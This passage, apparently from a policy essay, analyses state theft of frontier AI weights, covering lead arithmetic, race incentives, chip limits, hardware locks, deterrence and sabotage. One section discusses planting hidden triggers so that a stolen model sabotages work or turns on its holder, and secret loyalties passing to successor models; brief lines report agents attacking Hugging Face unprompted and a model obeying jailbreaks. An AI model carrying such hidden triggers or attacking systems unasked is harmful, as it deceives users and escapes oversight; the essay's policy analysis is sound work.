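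The model's age matters little for other uses. A year-old model can still compile dossiers on dissidents or help a weapons team, even if its developer has since built a better one. A lead in models can also matter less than how fast each country puts its models to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's while building them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than America does. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, warns that China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster.

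### Why a lead depends on secrecy

Suppose a developer's best model improves by 2 units a month. A state steals it, takes 2 months to get the copy working, and then improves the copy by 1.5 units a month. When the copy first works, the developer has made two more months of progress and is 4 units ahead. The gap then grows by half a unit a month, so a year after the theft it is 9 units.

If the state steals the developer's latest model every 6 months, the gap falls back to 4 units each time a new copy starts working, and it never exceeds 7.

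| Months since the first theft | Developer's progress | Gap after a single theft | Gap with a theft every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 7 | 7, falling to 4 when the second copy works |
| 12 | 24 | 9 | 6 |
| 14 | 28 | 10 | 7, falling to 4 when the third copy works |

With repeated thefts, the largest gap is 4 units plus half a unit for every month between thefts. If better security reduced thefts from one every six months to one every two years, the largest gap would rise from 7 units to 16. At the developer's pace, that would extend the lead from three and a half months to eight. Imperfect security can therefore preserve a lead, but only if it makes thefts rare.

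The thief's rate of 1.5 units a month is the most doubtful number in the example. It would be lower for a state that was short of chips, and higher for one that also stole the developer's research methods. If those methods raised the thief's rate to 2 units a month, the gap would stay at 4 units permanently after a single theft.

Chinese companies already recover much of the American lead without any known theft of weights. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, this should put the US companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the roughly seven months that others have measured. ChinaTalk suspects that following the Americans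 saves China somewhat more than that, because followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply and copy proven methods. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the gap to account for models that American companies have not yet released.

### Aschenbrenner's case for security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried most that China would steal a model that could automate AI research, just as its developer was about to use it to speed up progress enormously. He thought China could then do the same, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He did not think stealing GPT-4 would help China much.

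Aschenbrenner disagreed with people who believe that the United States could lose its secrets and still stay ahead by working faster. He argued that China might build data centres more quickly and take fewer precautions, so it could win with models of equal quality. Even if the United States stayed narrowly in front, he thought a lead of one or two months would be far less useful than one of one or two years, because the longer lead would let a developer spend an extra six months making its most powerful models safe, while the shorter one would leave no time to spare.

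He expected good security to slow research down. But he thought the country would be better off if every American company worked at 90 per cent of its normal speed and kept its secrets than if they all worked at full speed and lost them. In the example above, a 10 per cent slowdown would cut the developer's progress to 1.8 units a month. If the extra security reduced thefts to one every two years, the largest gap would still rise from 7 units to almost 11. If it only reduced them to one a year, the largest gap would stay at about 7 units, so the slowdown is worthwhile only if the security works well.

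Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would be years ahead if they protected their methods, but that they would leak the most important ones to China within 12 to 24 months. The gap in late 2026 fits his prediction of leaks, but it fits other explanations equally well, including distillation and the Chinese companies' own inventions.

Aschenbrenner's historical example supports secrecy about methods in particular. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could control a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to correct them, and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the German bomb project. If he is right, keeping one measurement secret was enough to preserve a lead.

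### Would a rival's gain be a grave harm?

Karnofsky seems to rank biological misuse by novices below the gravest risks, though others might think a terrorist attack with a virus would be much worse than a stolen model strengthening China. When he explained Anthropic's new policy, he said that helping novices make chemical and biological weapons was not in the highest-stakes category, the one he expected his readers to care about most. But he did not say that a Chinese lead was in that category, so his remark only partly supports the argument that such a lead would be worse.

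Anthropic argues more directly that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. China also exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. In a military contest, a state could put a new AI capability into use within weeks, and better AI would speed up its research on chips, materials and biotechnology.

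Anthropic also expects that a close race would make everyone less careful. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with the developers of these models and would benefit from the policies it recommends, so its view of the danger needs independent support.

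Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when energy, manufacturing, logistics and alliances also matter. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

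Harsher repression of more than a billion people in China would be a grave harm in itself, and Chinese repression sometimes reaches abroad, as the surveillance of a march in Vancouver shows. But a theft would probably add little to this harm, because China's own models are already good enough for most surveillance. A theft would do harm mainly through hacking and military uses. That harm would be worst if AI research sped up so much that a few months' advantage could decide the military balance, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

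### The danger of a monopoly

If a few months could decide the military balance, a country that kept its lead would gain power over all the others. *Hot Take*, a short online post questioning the value of securing AI companies, describes a world where nobody can steal a model. In that world, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, could dominate everyone else.

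A lead might also endanger the holder's own citizens. Anthropic's point about repression applies to any government, because leaders who no longer need many people to enforce their orders are harder to restrain. A few people inside a company could also gain control. Bauschard adds that if AI came to outweigh every other source of national strength, there would be no reason to assume the United States still controlled it.

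On this view, a theft could do some good. A second country with the same capability could refuse the first one's demands, and each would have to consider how the other might respond to an attack. People often make a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

The comparison is weaker for AI. A nuclear arsenal deters an attack because enough of it can survive to strike back, whereas two states with the same hacking model may hack each other. Equal models would not protect either country's citizens from their own government. A theft also shares the model with only one foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner points out that governments try hard to keep nuclear weapons from spreading even to states that would have only small arsenals.

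The danger of monopoly is therefore a strong reason to subject whoever leads to laws and outside inspection, but it does little to justify leaving weights unguarded, because nobody can choose which state steals them or what it does next.

A large lead might also affect whether rivals can agree to be careful. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States were far ahead, and Karnofsky has argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. But *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a bigger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations where an agreement makes sense for both sides. Both claims may be true, because the leader can risk making an offer but a rival that fears total defeat has little reason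 to trust it.

### Does better security make states race harder?

Protecting weights could speed up the race. If the loser can steal the winner's model and soon catch up, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Better security would raise the stakes, giving each side more reason to hurry.

Suppose a state values winning at +100, losing at −100 and a tie at 0, and that a theft turns any win into a tie. If the chance of a theft is *t*, then:

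difference between winning and losing = 200 × (1 − *t*)

With a 90 per cent chance of theft, winning is worth 20 more to the state than losing. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 50 per cent, winning is worth 100 more. Suppose that skipping some safety work would raise the state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Skipping it would be worth 4 with poor security and 20 with better security. If the state counted the added danger as a loss of 10, it would do the safety work with poor security but skip it with better security.

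This reasoning assumes that a theft results in a tie. But in the lead example, a single theft leaves the developer well ahead, and a thief with few chips might gain even less. The reasoning also assumes that each side is equally likely to steal from the other, expects this to happen, and cares mainly about lasting power.

*Hot Take* notes evidence against the argument. If theft made winning worthless, nobody should have invested much in AI while security was poor, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single round. The most likely explanation is that companies race for customers, and a foreign spy service with a secret copy of a model can't easily take those customers away. Theft therefore does little to reduce what a company gains by winning, so better security would add little to that gain. The argument fits governments better, but companies made most of the decisions about how fast to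 build frontier models in 2026.

Better security can also make it easier for a developer to slow down, because a developer that fears theft has less room to do so. Suppose the developer in the lead example starts seven months, or 14 units, ahead and halves its speed to 1 unit a month to work on safety. A rival that still advances 1.5 units a month would need 28 months to catch up. If the rival stole the developer's model at the start, it would need only 6 months, with 2 spent getting the copy working and 4 closing the 2-unit gap that opened in the meantime.

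Better security lets the leader be more cautious, but it also gives the follower more reason to hurry. The second effect would be larger if the follower could catch up just by trying harder. China probably can't do that easily because it is short of chips, and as of 2026 the leader's greater freedom to be cautious looks more important. The benefit disappears if the leader uses that freedom to build even faster.

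### Promises that depend on a lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's implied commitment to pause and included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, the appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

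A condition like this gives weight security a second purpose. If a company learned that China had stolen its latest model, it would have lost much of its lead over Chinese competitors and would no longer meet the condition for pausing. The theft could then make the company less careful with its next model, even if China never used the stolen one to attack anybody.

A national lead is not enough to meet the condition, because a company's competitors include other American companies. Two American companies could both be seven months ahead of China but level with each other. Neither would have a significant lead over its closest competitor, so neither would pause, and the country's advantage would not make its most dangerous models any safer.

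The condition is also hard to check. Companies keep their best models to themselves for months, so none of them knows exactly how far ahead it is. Karnofsky gave this kind of uncertainty as a reason not to promise a pause that depends on what competitors do. A company under commercial pressure could easily decide that its lead was too small to count as significant.

### Can the leader slow down and stay ahead?

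Seven months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He did not propose to halt training, but wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

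1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

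Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He claims that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. In the same essay, he urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wants limits on chip sales and unauthorised distillation, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he called for stronger protection against model theft.

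The New Indian Express criticises the essay for asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if China slows down even more. Suppose a developer with a 14-unit lead halves its speed from 2 units a month to 1 for two years. If its rival keeps advancing 1.5 units a month, the lead shrinks to 2 units. If the rival also halves its speed, the lead grows to 20.

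How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much China's progress relies on America's. ChinaTalk looked at restricting American companies' computing power and at restricting their use of AI in research. Either restriction would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a large cut in computing power would slow progress less than one might expect. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

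The other way would be for American companies to keep building models but wait longer before releasing them. If learning from their models sped China up by six months, waiting an extra six months might hardly change the gap. The delay would give the companies more time for safety tests, but it would not slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

Both forecasts assume that the weights stay secret. Longer release delays would leave more unreleased models for a state to steal, and a state that stole one in the first month of a six-month delay could be using it before any customer. The incentive to steal may already be growing. ChinaTalk reports an early estimate by Anthropic that new measures had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent.

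People who oppose slowing down point out how small the lead is. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules are too small a burden to decide the race. It estimates that ten times China's computing power is worth one to two years, and thinks the effect of safety rules is so slight that even its direction is uncertain. This is a good answer to objections to testing requirements, but slowing down for a year would use up far more of the lead than testing does.

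An agreement with China would reduce the danger of being overtaken, but a limit on the pace of AI research would be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express contrasts it with the arms treaties that capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. In the two-player race model, a follower stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chips are restricted. If that is right, showing China evidence of the risk of catastrophe might do more to bring about an agreement than widening the lead.

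Neither government welcomed the plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The two countries did set up a hotline for AI incidents that autumn, but this fell well short of an agreement on the speed of AI development.

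In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei acknowledged that leading gives his company, Anthropic, more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. He still opposed a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's efforts to lead push its rivals to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set a good example from second place.

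That admission weakens the case for any one company staying in front, but not the case for keeping the United States ahead of China. Amodei now wants a law that limits how far AI can take over its own development. If the law bound every American company, none of them would fall behind another by obeying it. The remaining risk would be that China caught up during the slowdown, and an early theft would make that much more likely.

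## Could chip limits, hardware locks or deterrence protect instead?

Other things besides secrecy and a lead in models may protect against a state thief. A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a stolen model the thief can run. A developer could also lock the weights to approved machines or plant hidden triggers that make a thief distrust the model, and a government could threaten to punish the theft. Only the chip shortage already affects a likely thief on a large scale. It would seriously hinder a state that wanted a stolen model for AI research, but would barely affect one that wanted it for hacking.

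### Liang Wenfeng's figures

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips but could get only 16,000, according to leaked minutes of a meeting with investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the minutes circulated online in late July 2026. Liang wanted Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* adds that the 200,000 chips would cover only the training run, not the research before it. Liang expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years.

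DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes. But Fan and Li (2026) report that the company suspended a fundraising round days after the remarks went viral, which makes a forgery less likely. The estimate is also rough, because Liang counted four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia GB300 without explaining how he compared them. Nvidia's B300 is rated to do 6.75 times as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI, so he may have overrated Huawei's chips.

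DeepSeek has sources of chips besides Huawei. It already had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang, the founder, also said it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably in breach of US export controls. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand.

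DeepSeek could therefore use more computing power than the 16,000 chips provide, but China as a whole is still very short of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. The main bottleneck is fast memory. If Huawei relied only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent.

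### Why running a model takes fewer chips

A state that steals a model has no need to train it, so it can ignore the figure of 200,000. It only needs enough chips to run the model. Memory gives a rough idea of the minimum, because the weights have to fit on the chips that use them. The more common version of the Ascend 950 has 128 gigabytes of memory. For a file of three terabytes:

3,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 24 chips per copy

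The chips also need room for the text the model is working on, so 32 chips per copy is a safer assumption. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could then hold 500 copies of the model, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. The thief could fit in more copies by storing the weights less precisely, but the copies would perform somewhat worse.

A chip allocation far too small to train a frontier model could therefore run hundreds of copies of one. Export controls that prevent training but leave a country with this many chips also make theft more attractive.

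Greenblatt drew a similar conclusion from his forecast that states would steal key early models. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he argues that export controls are particularly important but must cover the chips used to run models, not just try to prevent large training runs.

Controls aimed at training can miss those chips because running a model makes different demands on the hardware. The chips must reread the weights from memory to produce each new piece of text, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory speed than in arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 reads memory only twice as fast as the 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with the faster memory. According to Epoch AI, the two may offer equal memory speed for the same money. A rule based only on arithmetic speed would therefore underestimate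 how useful Huawei's chips are to a thief. Restricting the supply of fast memory would be more effective.

DeepSeek is already seeking many more chips for this kind of work. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre that would use at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. The chips would mainly run models, and Huawei might take more than a year to deliver them, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. At 32 chips per copy, the finished cluster could hold 5,000 copies of a stolen model, but DeepSeek could not serve its customers with any chips the government took for this.

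Two bills before the US Congress in July 2026 would tighten the controls. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from American cloud services, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, to make smuggling harder. Transformer considers renting perhaps the biggest gap in the existing rules, but a thief would be reluctant to load stolen weights onto an American company's servers, where someone might recognise them. The Chip Security Act would therefore do more to limit the use of a stolen model.

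### Which aims escape a chip shortage

The number of chips a state needs depends mostly on how many people or tasks the model has to serve.

| Use of the stolen model | Chips needed | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a few dozen organisations | Few: one team can share a handful of copies | Almost none |
| Weapons design and military planning | Few: the users are small groups of specialists | Slight |
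| Analysis of stolen secrets | Few to moderate, depending on the volume | Slight |
| Mass surveillance | Many, but smaller models can do most of the work | Moderate |
| Faster AI research | Many, both for the copies and for their experiments | Large |
| Economic strength | Many, if millions of people and companies are to use the model | Large |

The ratings are estimates based on the kind of work involved, since no state has published such figures. A state could also reduce the number of chips it needs by using the stolen model to train smaller ones, which would suit surveillance better than AI research.

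OpenAI's plans show how many chips automated research could take. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the company intended to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. If DeepSeek had stolen that system and given it every chip it owned, it would have had about an eighth of the labour and no chips left for experiments. In the earlier speed-up example, a thief short of chips gained about two months' worth of research instead of more than two years' worth. The Chinese government could reduce the shortage by pooling all its companies' chips, but other projects would then have to stop.

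Chip limits therefore substantially weaken the claim that only secrecy or a lead protects, at least where the danger is AI research, but they leave it almost unchanged for hacking and weapons design. They also weaken the claim that theft-robust safeguards do little against strategic aims, because a chip shortage continues after the thief has the weights. A defender of the argument could call having more chips another kind of lead, though unlike a lead in models, it still protects after a theft gives both countries the same model.

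The usual objection to export controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. There is some evidence that this is happening. Demand for Huawei's chips surged after DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on them, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*, and the Chinese company Meituan says it has trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. Transformer agrees but argues that catching up will take years, and those years may matter most. If Liang and Epoch AI are right about the shortage, the controls would limit what a state could do with a model stolen before the end of the decade, but they would be a poor basis for policy much beyond that.

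### Locks that tie weights to a machine

A chip shortage affects everything a country does with AI. A hardware lock would affect only the protected model, by preventing it from working on machines its developer has not approved. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several ways to do this:

- The developer encrypts the weights, and only a sealed area inside an approved chip can decrypt them.
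- The weights work only with the memory of one particular device, which has tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy.
- The manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. A company called Taalas makes chips of this kind, which produce text about ten times faster than ordinary AI chips.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices, shows how encryption can tie a model to one chip:

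1. The manufacturer gives the chip a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which decrypts the message. It fixes the private key inside the chip, where software cannot read it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a separate, random key.
3. The developer encrypts that random key with the chip's public key and sends both encrypted items to the device.
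4. The chip recovers the random key and decrypts the weights internally as it needs them.

Someone who copied the file from the device would get only scrambled numbers. *LLA* (2025) instead rearranges values inside the model so that it still runs, but badly, unless the chip has the right key. A state might try to repair such a model with further training rather than look for the key.

None of this is ready to stop a top-tier state. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the sealed areas in today's chips were not built to resist such an attacker, and they rely on dozens of other components, any of which could expose the weights. The paper proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computing internally. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands, so an attacker would have far fewer ways in. It would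 also erase its secrets if it detected an attempt to open it.

The complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop. The designers would also have to keep the loss of speed below a suggested 10 per cent and find a safe way to update the device. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, since customers still need to see the model's answers.

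A hardware lock stops a thief from using stolen weights only while the key remains secret, so it is closer to a form of secrecy than to a theft-robust safeguard. It also leaves the model exposed during training, because the developer has to change the weights constantly and *LLA* locks a model only after training has finished. A spy could take an unlocked copy from the training cluster or from the developer's own backup.

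Hardware locks are most useful for copies that leave the developer's best-protected site, such as those in partners' data centres or on an allied government's network. They make those copies easier to keep secret, so they hardly weaken the claim that only secrecy or a lead offers protection.

Weights built into a chip are a partial exception. A thief who stole 50 such chips would have 50 working copies and no easy way to make more. That might be enough for a team of hackers but would help a national research effort little. However, the developer would need to manufacture new chips for each model and would still have to guard the file used to make them.

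### Triggers that only the developer knows

A developer can also train the model to respond to a hidden trigger. Banerjee suggests the mildest version, a secret passphrase that the developer could use to prove that a suspicious service is using stolen weights. This works only if the thief lets outsiders send requests to the model, so it would help against a company that sold access to the copy or published it under another name, but not against an intelligence agency that ran it on a private network.

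The passphrase would be more convincing if the developer had given it and the expected answer to a neutral party before the theft. Otherwise the accused government could say that the developer had searched the other model for an odd response and claimed to have planted it. The passphrase might also stop working if the thief had distilled the stolen model into a new one.

A more aggressive version would make the thief afraid to use the model. In an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), the host, Rob Wiblin, imagined the United States announcing that it had planted triggers in the models its national security agencies used, which would make a model behave completely differently if it detected that another country was running it. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, replied that the idea alone might deter theft. A model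 is much less useful if it might contact its developer or work against whoever stole it, so even a bluff could have some effect.

A state that stole the model could defend itself by running it on an isolated network, where it could not contact anyone, by disguising requests as an American company's, and by testing the copy for as long as it liked. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, said in the same collection that a tester who tried a million inputs on the models of early 2025 would probably notice a hidden agenda. He expected more capable models to hide one better, and knew of no reliable way to find every possible trigger.

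Someone who holds the weights can at least examine the model's internal workings, which makes a search easier. But Davidson thought the most promising check might be to inspect how the developer gathered the training data and wrote the training code, which a thief with only the weights could not do. This gives the developer an advantage over the thief, though nobody knows how large it is.

The threat would affect some aims more than others. A hacker can easily check whether attack software works, and a translator can compare a suspicious passage with another model's version. AI research is harder to check. Davidson warned that a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helped to build. A state that used stolen weights to develop successor models would have to worry about all of them, including any it later gave to its armed forces.

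The developer's own users would also be at risk. If a trigger went off by mistake once in every billion requests, and the service handled a billion requests a day, the model would turn against about one legitimate user a day. A foreign spy who learned the trigger could do much more harm by setting it off throughout the US government. Dafoe was also concerned that such training might make models overreact to subtle cues or become more prone to subtle deception, and he wanted more research before anyone invested in it.

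A trigger that made the model stop working would be safer than one that made it sabotage its work, because a user would lose only one answer if it fired by mistake. Sabotage could also be disastrous if a rival had put the stolen model in charge of something like missile warning. But the thief would notice a shutdown sooner and could start trying to train the trigger away.

Dafoe saw one possible benefit for everyone, which was better methods for finding hidden behaviour in models. Thieves would have a reason to develop them, and developers would have to study the same problem to make their triggers last. The methods could also help find a model that had developed dangerous aims by accident.

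Unlike refusals and data filtering, a trigger does not depend on the subject of a request, so it is the best candidate for a safeguard in the weights that hinders strategic aims, including AI research. But nobody has shown that a trigger would survive a state's efforts to remove it, so for now it only slightly weakens the claim that such safeguards do little. The risk to legitimate users is also a good reason not to rely on one.

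### Punishing a theft

A government could discourage theft by making it too costly to attempt. A state that weighed the consequences would be deterred if:

chance of getting caught × chance of punishment once caught × cost of the punishment > gain from the theft

If both chances were 50 per cent, the harm from punishment would have to be more than four times the state's gain. If the chance of getting caught fell to 10 per cent, the harm would have to be more than 20 times the gain. Since intruders often remain undetected for years, catching more of them may be easier than finding a punishment that severe.

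Karnofsky makes the related point in the 80,000 Hours collection that stopping a state from stealing a model requires more security than making sure the state risks getting caught. A developer that could not reach SL5 might still be able to create that risk, and its government could then act on what the developer found.

In mid-2026 the United States had no declared policy on how it would respond to the theft of model weights. *AI Security Priorities* lists a national deterrence strategy among the field's top ten priorities and warns that foreign governments may expect few consequences for a theft. It proposes a detailed internal plan, mostly classified, and a shorter public statement that leaves some doubt about the exact response. Possible punishments include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

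The US government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, but proving it in public is harder, so the accused state can deny responsibility. A passphrase in the model could help if the copy ever appeared in public. A public warning might also draw attention to how valuable and poorly protected the weights are.

Sanctions would work best against companies that do business abroad. In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions against Chinese companies that distilled American models. Transformer wrote that putting Moonshot on a US trade blacklist would discourage American companies from using its models, but that it was unclear how much difference this would make. The same threat might stop a Chinese company from selling a product based on stolen weights. But an intelligence agency has no foreign customers to lose, and a government that valued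 the model highly enough might accept the damage to its companies.

Chip controls also leave the United States with less to threaten China with. If it already refuses to sell China its best chips, it cannot punish a theft by cutting them off. Selling the chips on condition that China did not steal weights would create a stronger threat, but it would also give China the computing power to run any weights it did steal. Because chip limits hinder AI research so much, that would probably be a bad exchange. Russia, Iran and North Korea are already under heavy sanctions, so more sanctions would deter them less.

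Threats of punishment therefore modestly weaken the claim that only secrecy or a lead offers protection. They are most credible against commercial use of stolen weights and least credible against secret use by spies or soldiers.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the more forceful threat of sabotage. They expect a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI to disrupt the rival's project by cyberattack or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage would then restrain both sides. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

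They treat terrorists and other rogue actors differently, because such threats are unlikely to deter these groups. Instead, they recommend nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, weights and dangerous capabilities out of these groups' hands. Their strategy shares the main premise of the argument against theft-robust safeguards, that states and terrorists pose different dangers and call for different protections. But it adds deterrence, alongside secrecy and a lead, as a protection against states.

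The paper is mainly about attempts to gain dominance, which a state can make without stealing anything. The threat of sabotage could still restrain a state that was using a stolen model for rapid AI research, because that would need large data centres, which are hard to hide. DeepSeek's planned computing infrastructure in Inner Mongolia, for example, would eventually draw about a gigawatt of power. A hacking unit with 32 chips in a basement would have little to fear. Sabotage would in effect create a chip shortage, so it has much the same limits as one.

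Critics of the strategy doubt that a government could tell when a rival had gone too far, since progress in AI is gradual and mostly invisible from outside. The rival could also spread its work across many sites or build them underground. After a theft, destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

The most serious objection is that an attack on another nuclear power's data centres could start a war. If the threat seems too dangerous to carry out, a rival may not believe it. A threat to delay the rival's project by a few months with a cyberattack would be more credible, but the attack would achieve less. The United States would also have to expect similar attacks, and it would have more to lose because it has far more AI computing power than China.

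Sabotage weakens the claim that only secrecy or a lead offers protection, but this applies just to large-scale AI research with a stolen model. Even there, sabotage delays the work at great risk, so it makes more sense as a last resort than as a replacement for guarding the weights.

### What talks could add

The AI incident hotline that the United States and China set up in autumn 2026 could make the theft of a model less dangerous, although it does not forbid either country to steal one. If a stolen model escaped control and began attacking foreign networks, the country that stole it could warn the other government that the attack was not deliberate. That country might have to admit the theft to do so, and would be more likely to call if it did not expect severe punishment. Deterrence and emergency cooperation can therefore work against each other.

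A promise not to steal weights would be hard to enforce, because each country would have to catch the other's spies to detect a breach. A limit on automated AI research would be more useful, since it would apply to both stolen and home-grown models, but it would not restrict hacking. Secure weight modules might eventually help each country prove which models it was running and where, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Until they exist, inspectors would have to rely on what they could learn about large data centres, and could easily miss a team of hackers using a stolen model on a few dozen chips.
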